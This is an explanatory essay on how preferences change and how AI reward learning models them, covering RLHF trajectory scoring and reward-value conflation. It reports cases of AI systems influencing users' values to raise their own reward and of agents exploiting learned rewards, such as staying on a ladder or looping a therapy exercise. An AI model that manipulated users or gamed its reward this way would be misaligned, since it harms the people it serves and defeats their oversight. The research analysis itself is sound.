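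| Reward to method | A promised, tangible reward makes an enjoyable activity less attractive, while praise makes it more so. | Good where the reward is only loosely tied to performance. Disputed for rewards tied to performance. |
| Method to product | Finishing a thing oneself makes it seem more valuable. | Fairly good for small goods and toys. One preregistered study found no effect on the valuation of financial portfolios. |
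| Choice to product | The chosen option gains value and the rejected one loses it. | Moderate in designs without the statistical flaw. One large study of risky choices found no effect. |
| Product to goal | Consuming a thing in a new bodily state raises or lowers its worth as a goal. | Good in rats after moderate training, but weaker after long training. |

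## What has changed when a preference changes

Mara built her own tables for years, but this spring she bought one. She now prefers buying to building, but the purchase alone doesn't show why. She may have learned something about building, or she may feel differently about the method, the goal or the product.

We can compare these explanations using the earlier figures, in which building is worth 56 to her (including 10 for enjoyment) and a good shop table is worth 51. Suppose the shop also sells a flimsy folding table for 3. She values it at 20, so buying it is worth 17.

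| Explanation | What changes | Building | Good shop table | Folding table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the old Mara) | Nothing | 56 | 51 | 17 |
| She now believes building takes longer | The cost of building rises from 30 to 40 | 46 | 51 | 17 |
| She no longer enjoys building | The 10 for enjoyment disappears | 46 | 51 | 17 |
| She has lost interest in having a table | Every table is worth a quarter of what it was | −1 | −21 | 2 |
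| Handmade tables have disappointed her | A sturdy handmade table is worth 90, not 100 | 49 | 51 | 17 |

If Mara has lost interest in having a table, she should buy the folding one. That explanation accounts for her leaving the workshop, but not for her paying for a good table. The other three all predict that she buys the good table. Making building cheaper wouldn't separate them, because a saving of 10 would bring her back to the workshop in each case. A useful test has to affect only one of the four:

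- *Belief about time.* Show her reliable evidence that the next table will take only as long as she used to expect. If a new belief drove her away, she goes back to building. In the other cases she already expects this, so the evidence changes nothing.
- *Enjoyment.* Offer her a free afternoon's work on a table that somebody else will keep. She declines only if she has stopped enjoying the work.
- *Interest in a table.* Before she buys, ask the most she would pay for a guaranteed sturdy table from the shop. She says 25 if she has lost interest and 100 otherwise.
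- *Disappointment.* Offer her one of two free, finished, sturdy tables, one from the shop and one by another amateur. She has a reason to favour the shop's table only if handmade ones have disappointed her. The amateur should be somebody else, because people tend to overvalue what they made themselves.

More than one test may come out positive, since disappointing tables could also have spoiled Mara's enjoyment of the work. The tests show only what she thinks now, so they can't establish which change came first. The questions can also influence her answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering, and that their answers depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options. If Mara prices the shop table but rates the handmade one, the difference between her answers may come from the questions.

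### Stable tastes and changing prices

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977) that economists should explain changes in behaviour without assuming changes in taste. On their view, people ultimately want basic things, such as the enjoyment of music, rather than market goods, such as records or timber. People use goods, time and skill to produce these basic things, and their tastes for them stay the same.

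Stigler and Becker's best-known example is a person who listens to more music the more she has already heard. They attribute this to practice, which has made her better at listening, rather than to an acquired taste. Each hour of listening now produces more enjoyment. Because the same amount of enjoyment takes her less time, she seeks more of it.

In a simple version of the model, t hours of woodwork at skill S produce S × t units of satisfaction. If an hour spent on something else is worth w to Mara, each unit costs her w/S. With w = 20 and S = 2, the cost is 10. It doubles to 20 if a promotion raises w to 40, or if her skill falls to 1 after two years without practice. Either change could lead her to buy things instead of making them, even though she cares about the satisfaction of making them as much as ever.

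This approach easily accounts for a new belief about how long building takes, and it can distinguish a rise in the value of Mara's time from a loss of skill. But it assumes that her basic tastes don't change. If she stops enjoying joinery for no apparent reason, Stigler and Becker would advise looking for a hidden cost, such as a sore back. That is good advice, because "her tastes changed" is an easy explanation for anything, but so is "her capacity to enjoy woodwork declined" unless somebody can measure that capacity separately from how much woodwork she does. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains.

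### New beliefs and new tastes

The philosopher Richard Bradley allows both beliefs and tastes to change. In "Becker's Thesis and Three Models of Preference Change" (2009), he works with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of an option is an average over the ways it could turn out:

V(A) = Σₓ P(X | A) · V(A and X)

A preference can therefore change because the agent's beliefs (the probabilities P) change or because its tastes (the desirabilities V of particular outcomes) change.

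For Mara, building a sturdy table was worth 100 − 30 + 10 = 80, and building a wobbly one was worth 20 − 30 + 10 = 0. With a 70 per cent chance of a sturdy table, building was worth 0.7 × 80 = 56. Her disappointment with handmade tables could lower that value in two ways. If several of them have worked loose, she may put the chance of a sturdy one at only 60 per cent, which lowers the value of building to 48. Or she may be as confident as before but like a sturdy handmade table less, so that building a sturdy one is worth 70 and the value of building falls to 0.7 × 70 = 49. She buys a table in either case, but better glue would solve only the first problem.

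Whether a preference change counts as a change of taste or of belief depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose Mara assigns a desirability of 90 to a sturdy table after a quick build and 70 to one after a slow build, and thinks the two equally likely. If she then learns that every build is slow, the desirability of "building a sturdy table" falls from 80 to 70. This looks like a change of taste, but she still values each of the two more specific outcomes as before, and only her belief about the time has changed. Her choices may not show which kind of change occurred, because in Jeffrey's theory different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same preferences.

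Bradley's distinction separates Mara's new belief about time from a loss of enjoyment, but it can't distinguish a new taste in methods from a new taste in products, since both alter V. The theory would have to identify which features of an option she cares about to tell those two tastes apart.

### Properties that come to matter

Franz Dietrich and Christian List supply such features in "Where Do Preferences Come From?" (2013). Each option x has a set of properties P(x). At any time only some properties motivate the agent, and M is the set of those that do. The agent's ranking follows the rule

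x is at least as good as y, given M, if and only if P(x) ∩ M ≥ P(y) ∩ M

where P(x) ∩ M contains the properties of x that currently motivate her, and ≥ is a ranking of combinations of properties. That ranking stays fixed. Her preferences change when a property enters or leaves M.

Dietrich and List derive the rule from two conditions, given some assumptions about which sets M are possible. First, an agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, her ranking of two options must stay the same if she starts to care about a further property that neither has. If Mara comes to care about drawers and neither table has any, she has no new reason to change which one she prefers.

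The ranking of combinations needn't be a sum, so it can represent somebody who is proud of a sturdy table she made and embarrassed by a wobbly one. For illustration, though, give each property a score and add them up:

| Property | Score | Build | Good shop table | Folding table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provides a surface to eat at | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a sturdy, permanent table | 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
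| Involves absorbing work | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Takes several weekends | −30 | Yes | No | No |
| Costs a lot of money | −25 | No | Yes | No |
| Has an uneven top | −10 | Yes | No | No |

At first, everything except the uneven top motivates Mara. Building scores 30, the shop table 25 and the folding table 10, so she builds. If absorbing work stops motivating her, or if she begins to mind uneven tops, either change alone lowers building to 20 and she buys the shop table. If she instead stops caring about having a sturdy, permanent table, building scores −10, the shop table −15 and the folding table 10, so she buys the folding table.

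Dietrich and List's theory can therefore distinguish changes in how an agent evaluates a method, a goal or a product. But an agent who loses interest in the work will still rank these three options the same way as one who starts to mind uneven tabletops. To tell the two changes apart, we need options that separate the properties, such as an afternoon of woodwork without a table to keep, or an uneven table that somebody else made.

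The theory's basic formula takes each option's properties as given, so it can't represent Mara's mistaken belief about how long building takes. A property also either motivates her or doesn't, so the formula can't easily represent enjoyment that fades gradually from 10 to 4. Finally, the theory doesn't explain why a property enters or leaves M, which matters if we want to know whether the change was reasonable.

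### When is a change reasonable?

A change of preference based on a new belief is as reasonable as the belief. Changes of taste are harder to assess. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they aren't aware of, because wanting it is frustrating. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Strictly, the fox changes his belief about the grapes, but Elster was mainly interested in the corresponding change of preference.

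He contrasted this with learning from experience and with deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. One sign of sour grapes is that the old preference returns when the option does. Suppose Mara's shared workshop closes and within a month she finds joinery dull. If the workshop reopens and she is immediately keen again, she probably hadn't learned anything about joinery. The sign isn't conclusive, because a preference that began as sour grapes may persist as a habit even after the option returns.

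Donald Bruckner replied in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that preferences shaped by what is available are often perfectly rational, and that we should ask how the person herself appraises them. Someone who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and grows to love teaching may have adapted without noticing, but she needn't be deceiving herself. A person's approval of her preference is weaker evidence that it is rational when the same circumstances shaped both, as may happen to someone who has never had better options.

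Elster asks how a preference arose. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) asks instead whether acquiring an end can serve other ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which. She decides to become a surgeon and later pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

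Schmidtz distinguishes the reasons for *choosing* an end from the reasons for *pursuing* it, so surgery can be more than a means to having a career even if Kate chose it in order to have one. He says that he may have cultivated his love of writing partly to help him get a university job, but it doesn't follow that he would stop writing when he retired. Surgery and settling on a career also depend on each other differently from an ordinary means and end. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason to continue. But once she has settled on surgery, she no longer needs to pursue the aim of settling on a career, and that aim returns only if she rejects surgery and wants something new.

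Mara may have taken up joinery because she wanted something absorbing to do at weekends. Her choice was reasonable even if she now does joinery for its own sake, and if she gives it up, she may again need a weekend pursuit. That need explains why she had reason to adopt *some* end, but not why it should be joinery. Schmidtz thinks that ends people never chose, such as survival and being good at what they do, can help them choose between possible ends.

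Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns someone who can't fully judge the candidates in advance. A student takes a class in classical music because she suspects the music has a value she can't yet appreciate. The prospect of a good grade might get her to class, but she also hopes to come to care about the music itself. Callard calls such a reason *proleptic*. The student acts on a value she knows she only partly grasps, and she sees her present indifference as a shortcoming.

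Stigler and Becker would say that the same student is learning to produce more of an enjoyment she always wanted. If she later goes deaf, their account predicts that she will have no further use for the music, because she wanted only the enjoyment. On the other account, she has come to value the music itself and may still want orchestras to survive.

Callard's account explains how a student can reasonably learn to value something new, even though no calculation from his current tastes could fully justify doing so. But a recruit to a cult may also feel that he is beginning to see a value he can't yet explain. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the value is real, or at least whether the person remains free to decide that it isn't. Both questions matter more when someone else is directing the change.

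### When an assistant can cause the change

Suppose an AI assistant can influence the evaluations by which people judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this situation by extending the usual framework of reinforcement learning. As before, there are states s and actions a. They add θ (the Greek letter theta), which stands for the person's current outlook and determines her reward function R_θ. The system's action affects both what happens next and how she will evaluate things:

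T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of moving to state s′ and outlook θ′

R_θ(s, a, s′) = how good that step is, according to someone with outlook θ

Counting θ as part of the state would not settle which outlook should evaluate each step. A person can judge a situation from an outlook she wouldn't have if she were in it. For example, she may say now that she would hate to become a happy gambler.

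In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his natural outlook. With that outlook, he gives showing them −100 and doing nothing 10. As a believer, he gives showing them 100 and doing nothing −100. Over three steps, starting from his natural outlook, the totals are:

| What the system does | Judged by his natural outlook | Judged as a believer | Judged by his outlook at each step |
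|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows them | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always shows them | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

A system that maximises his total satisfaction over three steps will turn him into a believer, because two steps of approval outweigh the initial objection. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. But limiting how far ahead a system plans does not always prevent such problems. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead would miss the harm.

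Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what the system should maximise, and apply them to this example and to one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the second example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant can either encourage him or leave him alone.

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | Shows conspiracy theories? | Encourages the poet? |
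|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The one he would have had at each step without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how his outlook develops | No | No |
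| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers choose as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook he could reach | No | No |

Initial reward looks safe in the first example only because the user starts with his natural outlook. If he started as a believer, the system would keep him a believer. Initial reward also fails the poet, because the system would hold him to his ambition even though fulfilling it makes him miserable, with a reward of −10 for every step he remains a poet.

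The last criterion, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy π only if

expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

for every outlook θ the person could reach. Among the permitted policies, the system must then choose one that no other improves on for some outlook without making it worse for another. Always showing conspiracy theories fails, because the user's natural outlook gives it −300 and gives doing nothing 30.

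ParetoUD and the constrained criterion avoid both bad outcomes, but in these examples they do so by never acting. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an AI trainer that can nudge a tired woman to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has more energy, she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy example, so any criterion that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. If they are right, no such criterion can be correct in both cases.

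### Which evaluation did the assistant alter?

The numbers don't show what the change was about. Carroll and colleagues intend θ to cover anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. They agree it seems strange to call a new belief a new reward function, but doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice. So the model could represent all four explanations of Mara's purchase as a change in θ.

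In one of their examples, only the evaluation of a method changes. A person and a robot cook soup in a video game. The person wants a high score but also has preferences about two jobs, putting onions in pots and carrying out finished soups. Each soup scores 25 points and requires three onions. The person gets a further θ for each onion and 1 − θ for each soup carried out. Doing a job makes her like it more, so θ moves halfway towards 1 with each onion and halfway towards 0 with each soup.

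Someone who cares only about carrying soups (θ = 0) can get 25 + 1 = 26 per soup, while someone who cares only about onions (θ = 1) can get 25 + 3 = 28. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates from a person who starts at θ = 0 until she gives up and starts carrying onions. After three onions, her θ has risen to 0.875. A robot that maximises her initial reward instead has a reason to keep her away from onions, even when using one would raise the score, in case she comes to like them. Her goal stays the same throughout, so she can still tell whether the team is doing well. In both cases, the problem seems to be that the robot obstructs her.

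The same framework can show why it matters which evaluation an assistant alters. Suppose Mara gets no pleasure from building and plans to buy the shop table, which is worth 51 to her. An assistant could intervene in three ways:

- *Method.* It teaches her joinery, which raises her chance of a sturdy table to 80 per cent and leads her to enjoy the work. She then builds.
- *Product.* It gets her a wobbly table for 5 and persuades her that a wobbly table is as good as a sturdy one.
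- *Goal.* It talks her out of wanting a table, so that every table is worth a quarter of what it was, and she gets none.

| What the assistant changes | Gain or loss by her old evaluation | Gain or loss by her new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 54 − 51 = +3 | 64 − 51 = +13 |
| Product | 15 − 51 = −36 | 95 − 55 = +40 |
| Goal | 0 − 51 = −51 | 0 − (−21) = +21 |

Mara approves of the joinery lessons by both her old and new evaluations, so ParetoUD would permit them. Both give a table the same value, and the lessons make her more likely to build a good one. But if the lessons only made her enjoy the work, building would be worth 46 by her old evaluation, and she would have a reason to object.

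The assistant turns a failure into a success by changing how she judges the product. If it had instead pointed out that her floor is uneven and that a felt pad would stop the wobble, she could have applied her old standard to better information.

Talking her out of the goal is hardest to assess, because the goal was her measure of success. If she wanted a table only for dinners with friends, she can still judge the advice by whether it serves those dinners, and the assistant may have helped her if her friends prefer restaurants. If she wanted a table for its own sake, she has no further goal by which to judge the advice. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health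 instead, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

Approval after the event is therefore a poor safeguard. This is a problem for Kanwal and Tran, who argue that designers should regulate how AI systems influence preferences over time. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in knowledge, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation, and that leave people able to act under uncertainty. Alice may sincerely endorse her new habits on reflection, so their proposal must rely mainly on the protection against manipulation, which requires a standard independent of her approval. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their model, which can't directly express a person's preferences about how her outlook should change.

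Other recent papers also examine how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral preferences shift over time, an AI system should follow some shifts and ignore others. For instance, if someone was still working out her view while answering, there is a good case for counting her later answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations. This is harder because a person who resists an assistant's influence may still change her mind when everyone around her does.

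### Should an assistant aim at preferences at all?

These difficulties might suggest that preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. Mara's preference for the shop table isn't enough for an assistant to work out what to suggest when she needs a bookcase. If she prefers the shop table because she is tired of joinery, the assistant should suggest buying a bookcase, but if it's because the tables she built wobbled, she might happily build one and screw it to the wall.

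Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as beauty, honesty or health, then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and finally decides. The weighing may fail. For example, someone choosing between political freedom in a poor country and material security in an unfree one may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. An assistant that assigned each option a single number would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have.

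Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider aiming at *informed* preferences, meaning what the person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. This works when Mara is mistaken about how long building takes, but not when her values change, through drift or by choice, because neither the old nor the new values need be better informed. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow norms for its role, which the people affected should agree on. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values, leaves hard choices to her, and lets her values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others on her behalf. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and objects that current training methods treat preferences and the values behind them as uniform and unchanging.

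A defender of preferences can point out that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, and that a good assistant must still learn each user's preferences. The defender can add that any norm about good assistance can be written as a preference over whole histories, such as "Mara has a table and nobody manipulated her". Carroll and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. Once we have chosen how to score complete histories, an ordinary reward function can represent the scores if each state records everything so far.

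That reply shows that preferences can express the norm, but not that we can use them to decide which norm to adopt. In the earlier attempt to write every method into the outcome, the description similarly recorded a judgement that somebody had already made. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that their proof takes the scoring of histories as given and doesn't help anyone choose it.

A stronger reply is that if other people help decide what good assistance is, they may decide that an assistant should steer Mara back to the workshop because handwork is good for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to respect her autonomy, which would rule this out, but then her own view of how to spend her weekends has to count even when others think it mistaken. So on matters that mainly affect her, a norm of good assistance would still give her preferences much of the authority they had before.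 It would also limit how an assistant may change them and require the assistant to find out the reasons behind them.

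## Inferring from choices what a person wants as an end and as a means

An assistant often has to infer a person's reasons from her choices alone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream and eat vegetables for her health. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables for her health.

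Repeating the same choice doesn't help. Suppose the probability that Alice picks vegetables is

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is how much better they seem to her overall. This is the *logistic function*, which gives 50 per cent when x is 0 and approaches 100 per cent as x grows. If she likes the taste of vegetables better by 2 and ignores health, she picks them σ(2) = 88 per cent of the time. If she likes the taste of ice cream better by 3 but thinks the health benefit of vegetables is worth 5, x is again 2, and she again picks vegetables 88 per cent of the time.

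The assistant can learn more by offering her an ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables. The Alice who enjoys vegetables still picks them 88 per cent of the time, but the Alice who cares about her health now picks the ice cream σ(3) = 95 per cent of the time.

### Three ways to score a trajectory

In a common form of reward learning, researchers show a person two short trajectories, such as two clips of a robot moving, and ask which she prefers. They then search for the reward function that best explains her answers and train an AI system to maximise it. This is a type of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The researchers must assume that she gives each trajectory a score, and that the difference between the scores determines how likely she is to choose each one.

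Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three possible scores for a trajectory that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T:

- *Partial return* = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ). This is the total reward collected along the way.
- *Cumulative advantage* = Σ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ)]. V*(s) is the future reward from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the future reward if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. Each term is 0 for the best action and negative for a worse one.
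- *Bootstrapped return* = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T). V is the person's own estimate of future reward from the last state, which may be wrong.

Their example is a robot in a grid whose user wants it to reach a treasure quickly. In a simple version, the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. The treasure is worth 10 points, and each step subtracts 1. Trajectory A takes the robot one step left, to cell 1. Trajectory B takes it two steps right, to cell 4.

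A user who knows that the left wall is solid should prefer B, because it brings the robot closer to the treasure. But she may believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She should then prefer A, because the robot would need only one more step. The three scores are:

| Score | A, if she thinks the wall is solid | B, if she thinks the wall is solid | A, if she thinks the grid wraps around | B, if she thinks the grid wraps around |
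|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

Partial return is higher for A whatever she believes, because A is shorter. Bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage are both higher for B if she thinks the wall is solid, and higher for A if she thinks the grid wraps around. These two scores also give the same difference between A and B. Both trajectories have the same start and predictable steps, so the cumulative advantage of each is its bootstrapped return minus the same constant, V*(s₀).

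Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return lead to different conclusions when the user is wrong about the layout. Suppose the wall is solid, but she thinks the grid wraps around and chooses A. A learner that uses cumulative advantage assumes she knows the true layout. Moving left then makes sense only if something at the left end is rewarding, so the learner infers a reward there and sends the robot to the wall. A learner that uses bootstrapped return estimates r and V separately. With enough varied choices, it can attribute her choice to a mistaken V and still learn that she wants the treasure.

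Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices, but needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the two trajectories being compared ended in the same state, because V(s_T) then cancels out, much as health does when Alice's ice cream is as healthy as her vegetables. The test favoured the method because the simulated people chose exactly as it assumed.

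Marklund and Van Roy also prove a general result. They assume that some reward function represents the person's preferences about the long run, and that she prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first. Some pair of functions r and V then fits her choices, and in any pair that fits, r correctly represents her preferences about the long run. The result holds even if she imagines the future incorrectly, but only if she believes that no partial trajectory permanently affects how often each state occurs. This is a serious restriction, because people often choose one course of action over another to avoid permanent harm.

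### Regret in human choices

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed cumulative advantage as a model of human choice. They call its negative *regret*, so lower regret is better. They compared this model with partial return in an online experiment.

Participants first learned to steer a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, and some cells had a coin worth a dollar or a roadblock costing one. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short trajectories. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

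A model's *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly it predicted the answers, and is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people actually gave. The loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for assigning 50 per cent to every answer. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answers people gave. The regret model therefore predicted people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

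Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn a reward function from the answers, then found the best way to drive the van under that function. With many answers, both models led to near-optimal driving. With few answers, the regret model did so more often. The comparison gave the partial return model an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to improve its results. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse than random driving.

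One problem with partial return is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions about choices between two trajectories of equal length. Suppose each step has a reward of -1 and the learner adds 2 to every reward. The predictions stay the same, but each step now has a reward of 1, so the van can keep collecting reward by never arriving.

The experiment doesn't show whether regret or bootstrapped return is the better model when people are mistaken about their environment, because the researchers had taught participants how the grid worked. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either a decision's quality or its outcome, depending on their training and how researchers ask. For example, if someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the purchase scores well on partial return because of the prize, but poorly on regret because buying was a bad bet.

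*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with. It also notes that the predominant RLHF method for language models can be derived from either partial return or regret. The method alone therefore doesn't determine whether the numbers it learns represent rewards or advantages.

### When a small error makes the agent stop halfway

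Mistaking a means for an end might seem harmless, since the agent would still be pursuing something the person wants. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that it can lead to the worst possible result:

- In the *common* state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- In the *instrumental* state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
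- In the *terminal* state, the reward is M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/25. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 25 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so a round takes 27 steps. Now suppose a learner gets every reward right except that it assigns +1 instead of −1 to the instrumental state. The average rewards per step are:

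| What the agent does | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps completing the task | (1 + 20) / 27 ≈ 0.78 | (−1 + 20) / 27 ≈ 0.70 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay in the instrumental state forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest possible, although it could have earned 0 by never leaving the common state. Any learned reward x above about 0.77 for the instrumental state has this effect, because staying earns x per step, while completing the task earns only (x + 20)/27. If ε were 1/100, rounds would take longer and the threshold would fall to about 0.20.

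A learner could easily make this error by confusing reward with value. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the instrumental state has a value of 17.6 and the terminal state 19.3, so someone watching the agent would be almost as pleased to see it reach the instrumental state as the terminal one.

Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

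for some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale the rewards, without affecting which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation. In the example, a β of 0.11 gives the instrumental state a reward of 0.89 × (−1) + 0.11 × 17.6 ≈ 1.05 and the terminal state about 19.9. That is almost exactly the mistaken reward function above, so a mixture that is 89 per cent correct can still produce the worst outcome.

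They prove three theorems:

1. *Slight conflation can be enough.* For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises r̂ in the three-state example earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.
2. *A common learning method can produce complete conflation.* Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes partial return. It has unlimited data, every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others. The learned reward then equals the person's value function plus a constant.
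3. *The same method fails in the three-state example.* If people value the states correctly, the agent earns −1 whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/25, M has to be only slightly more than 1.04.

The second theorem holds because both steps start in the same state, so the reward there cancels out. The person's choice depends only on her estimates of the future from the states the two steps lead to. The learner's model does not include such estimates, so it treats the difference between them as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues add that with longer trajectories, the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value.

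The failure is likely when the agent can't often visit states with high reward but can often visit states that have high value and a reward well below average. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin by asking a patient to put off washing his hands for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward is high for each short delay, and a cured patient stops coming, the system maximizes that reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

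The first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one for future work. They also acknowledge that a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value in real settings. The theorems therefore show how a failure can happen, but not how often it does.

### The agent on the ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play video games using rewards learned from people. The games also have their own scores, so the researchers could check whether an agent was really playing well.

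In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This case has both features of a risky environment, because the agent could collect the learned reward on the ladder at every step and completing the level would have ended the game.

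In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think this reflects a separate error, in which the learned reward counted almost catching the suspect as an achievement. These agents are from 2018, so they are poor evidence about how often current systems fail this way.

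Designers can make the same mistake when they write rewards by hand. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards without ever reaching the goal.

### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Rewarding progress can help an agent learn faster, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ measures how promising a state is and γ is the discount factor. Dayan used this method to explain liking.

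Suppose Φ is minus the cyclist's distance from the goal in metres, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Riding from 10 metres away to 8 then adds 2 to the reward, and drifting back to 10 subtracts 2, so riding in a full circle adds nothing overall.

With discounting, the bonuses over an endless trajectory add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

because all the other terms cancel. The total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. The best policy without the bonuses is therefore still the best with them.

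We can apply shaping to the three-state example by setting Φ to 0 for the common state, 10 for the instrumental state and 15 for the terminal state. Without discounting, the agent gains 10 when it reaches the instrumental state, gains 5 when it moves on to the terminal state and loses 15 when it returns to the common state. If it stays in the instrumental state, its bonus is 10 − 10 = 0, so it still earns −1 per step and has no reason to stop there.

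The mistaken reward function, by contrast, added 2 for every step spent in the instrumental state and nothing for staying in the common state. No choice of Φ could produce this, because without discounting, a shaping bonus for staying in the same state is always 0. A learned reward need not have the shaping form, since it is fitted only to explain people's choices. If people choose a trajectory because it ends in a promising state, the learned reward function may reward the agent for being in that state, whereas shaping would reward it only for getting there.

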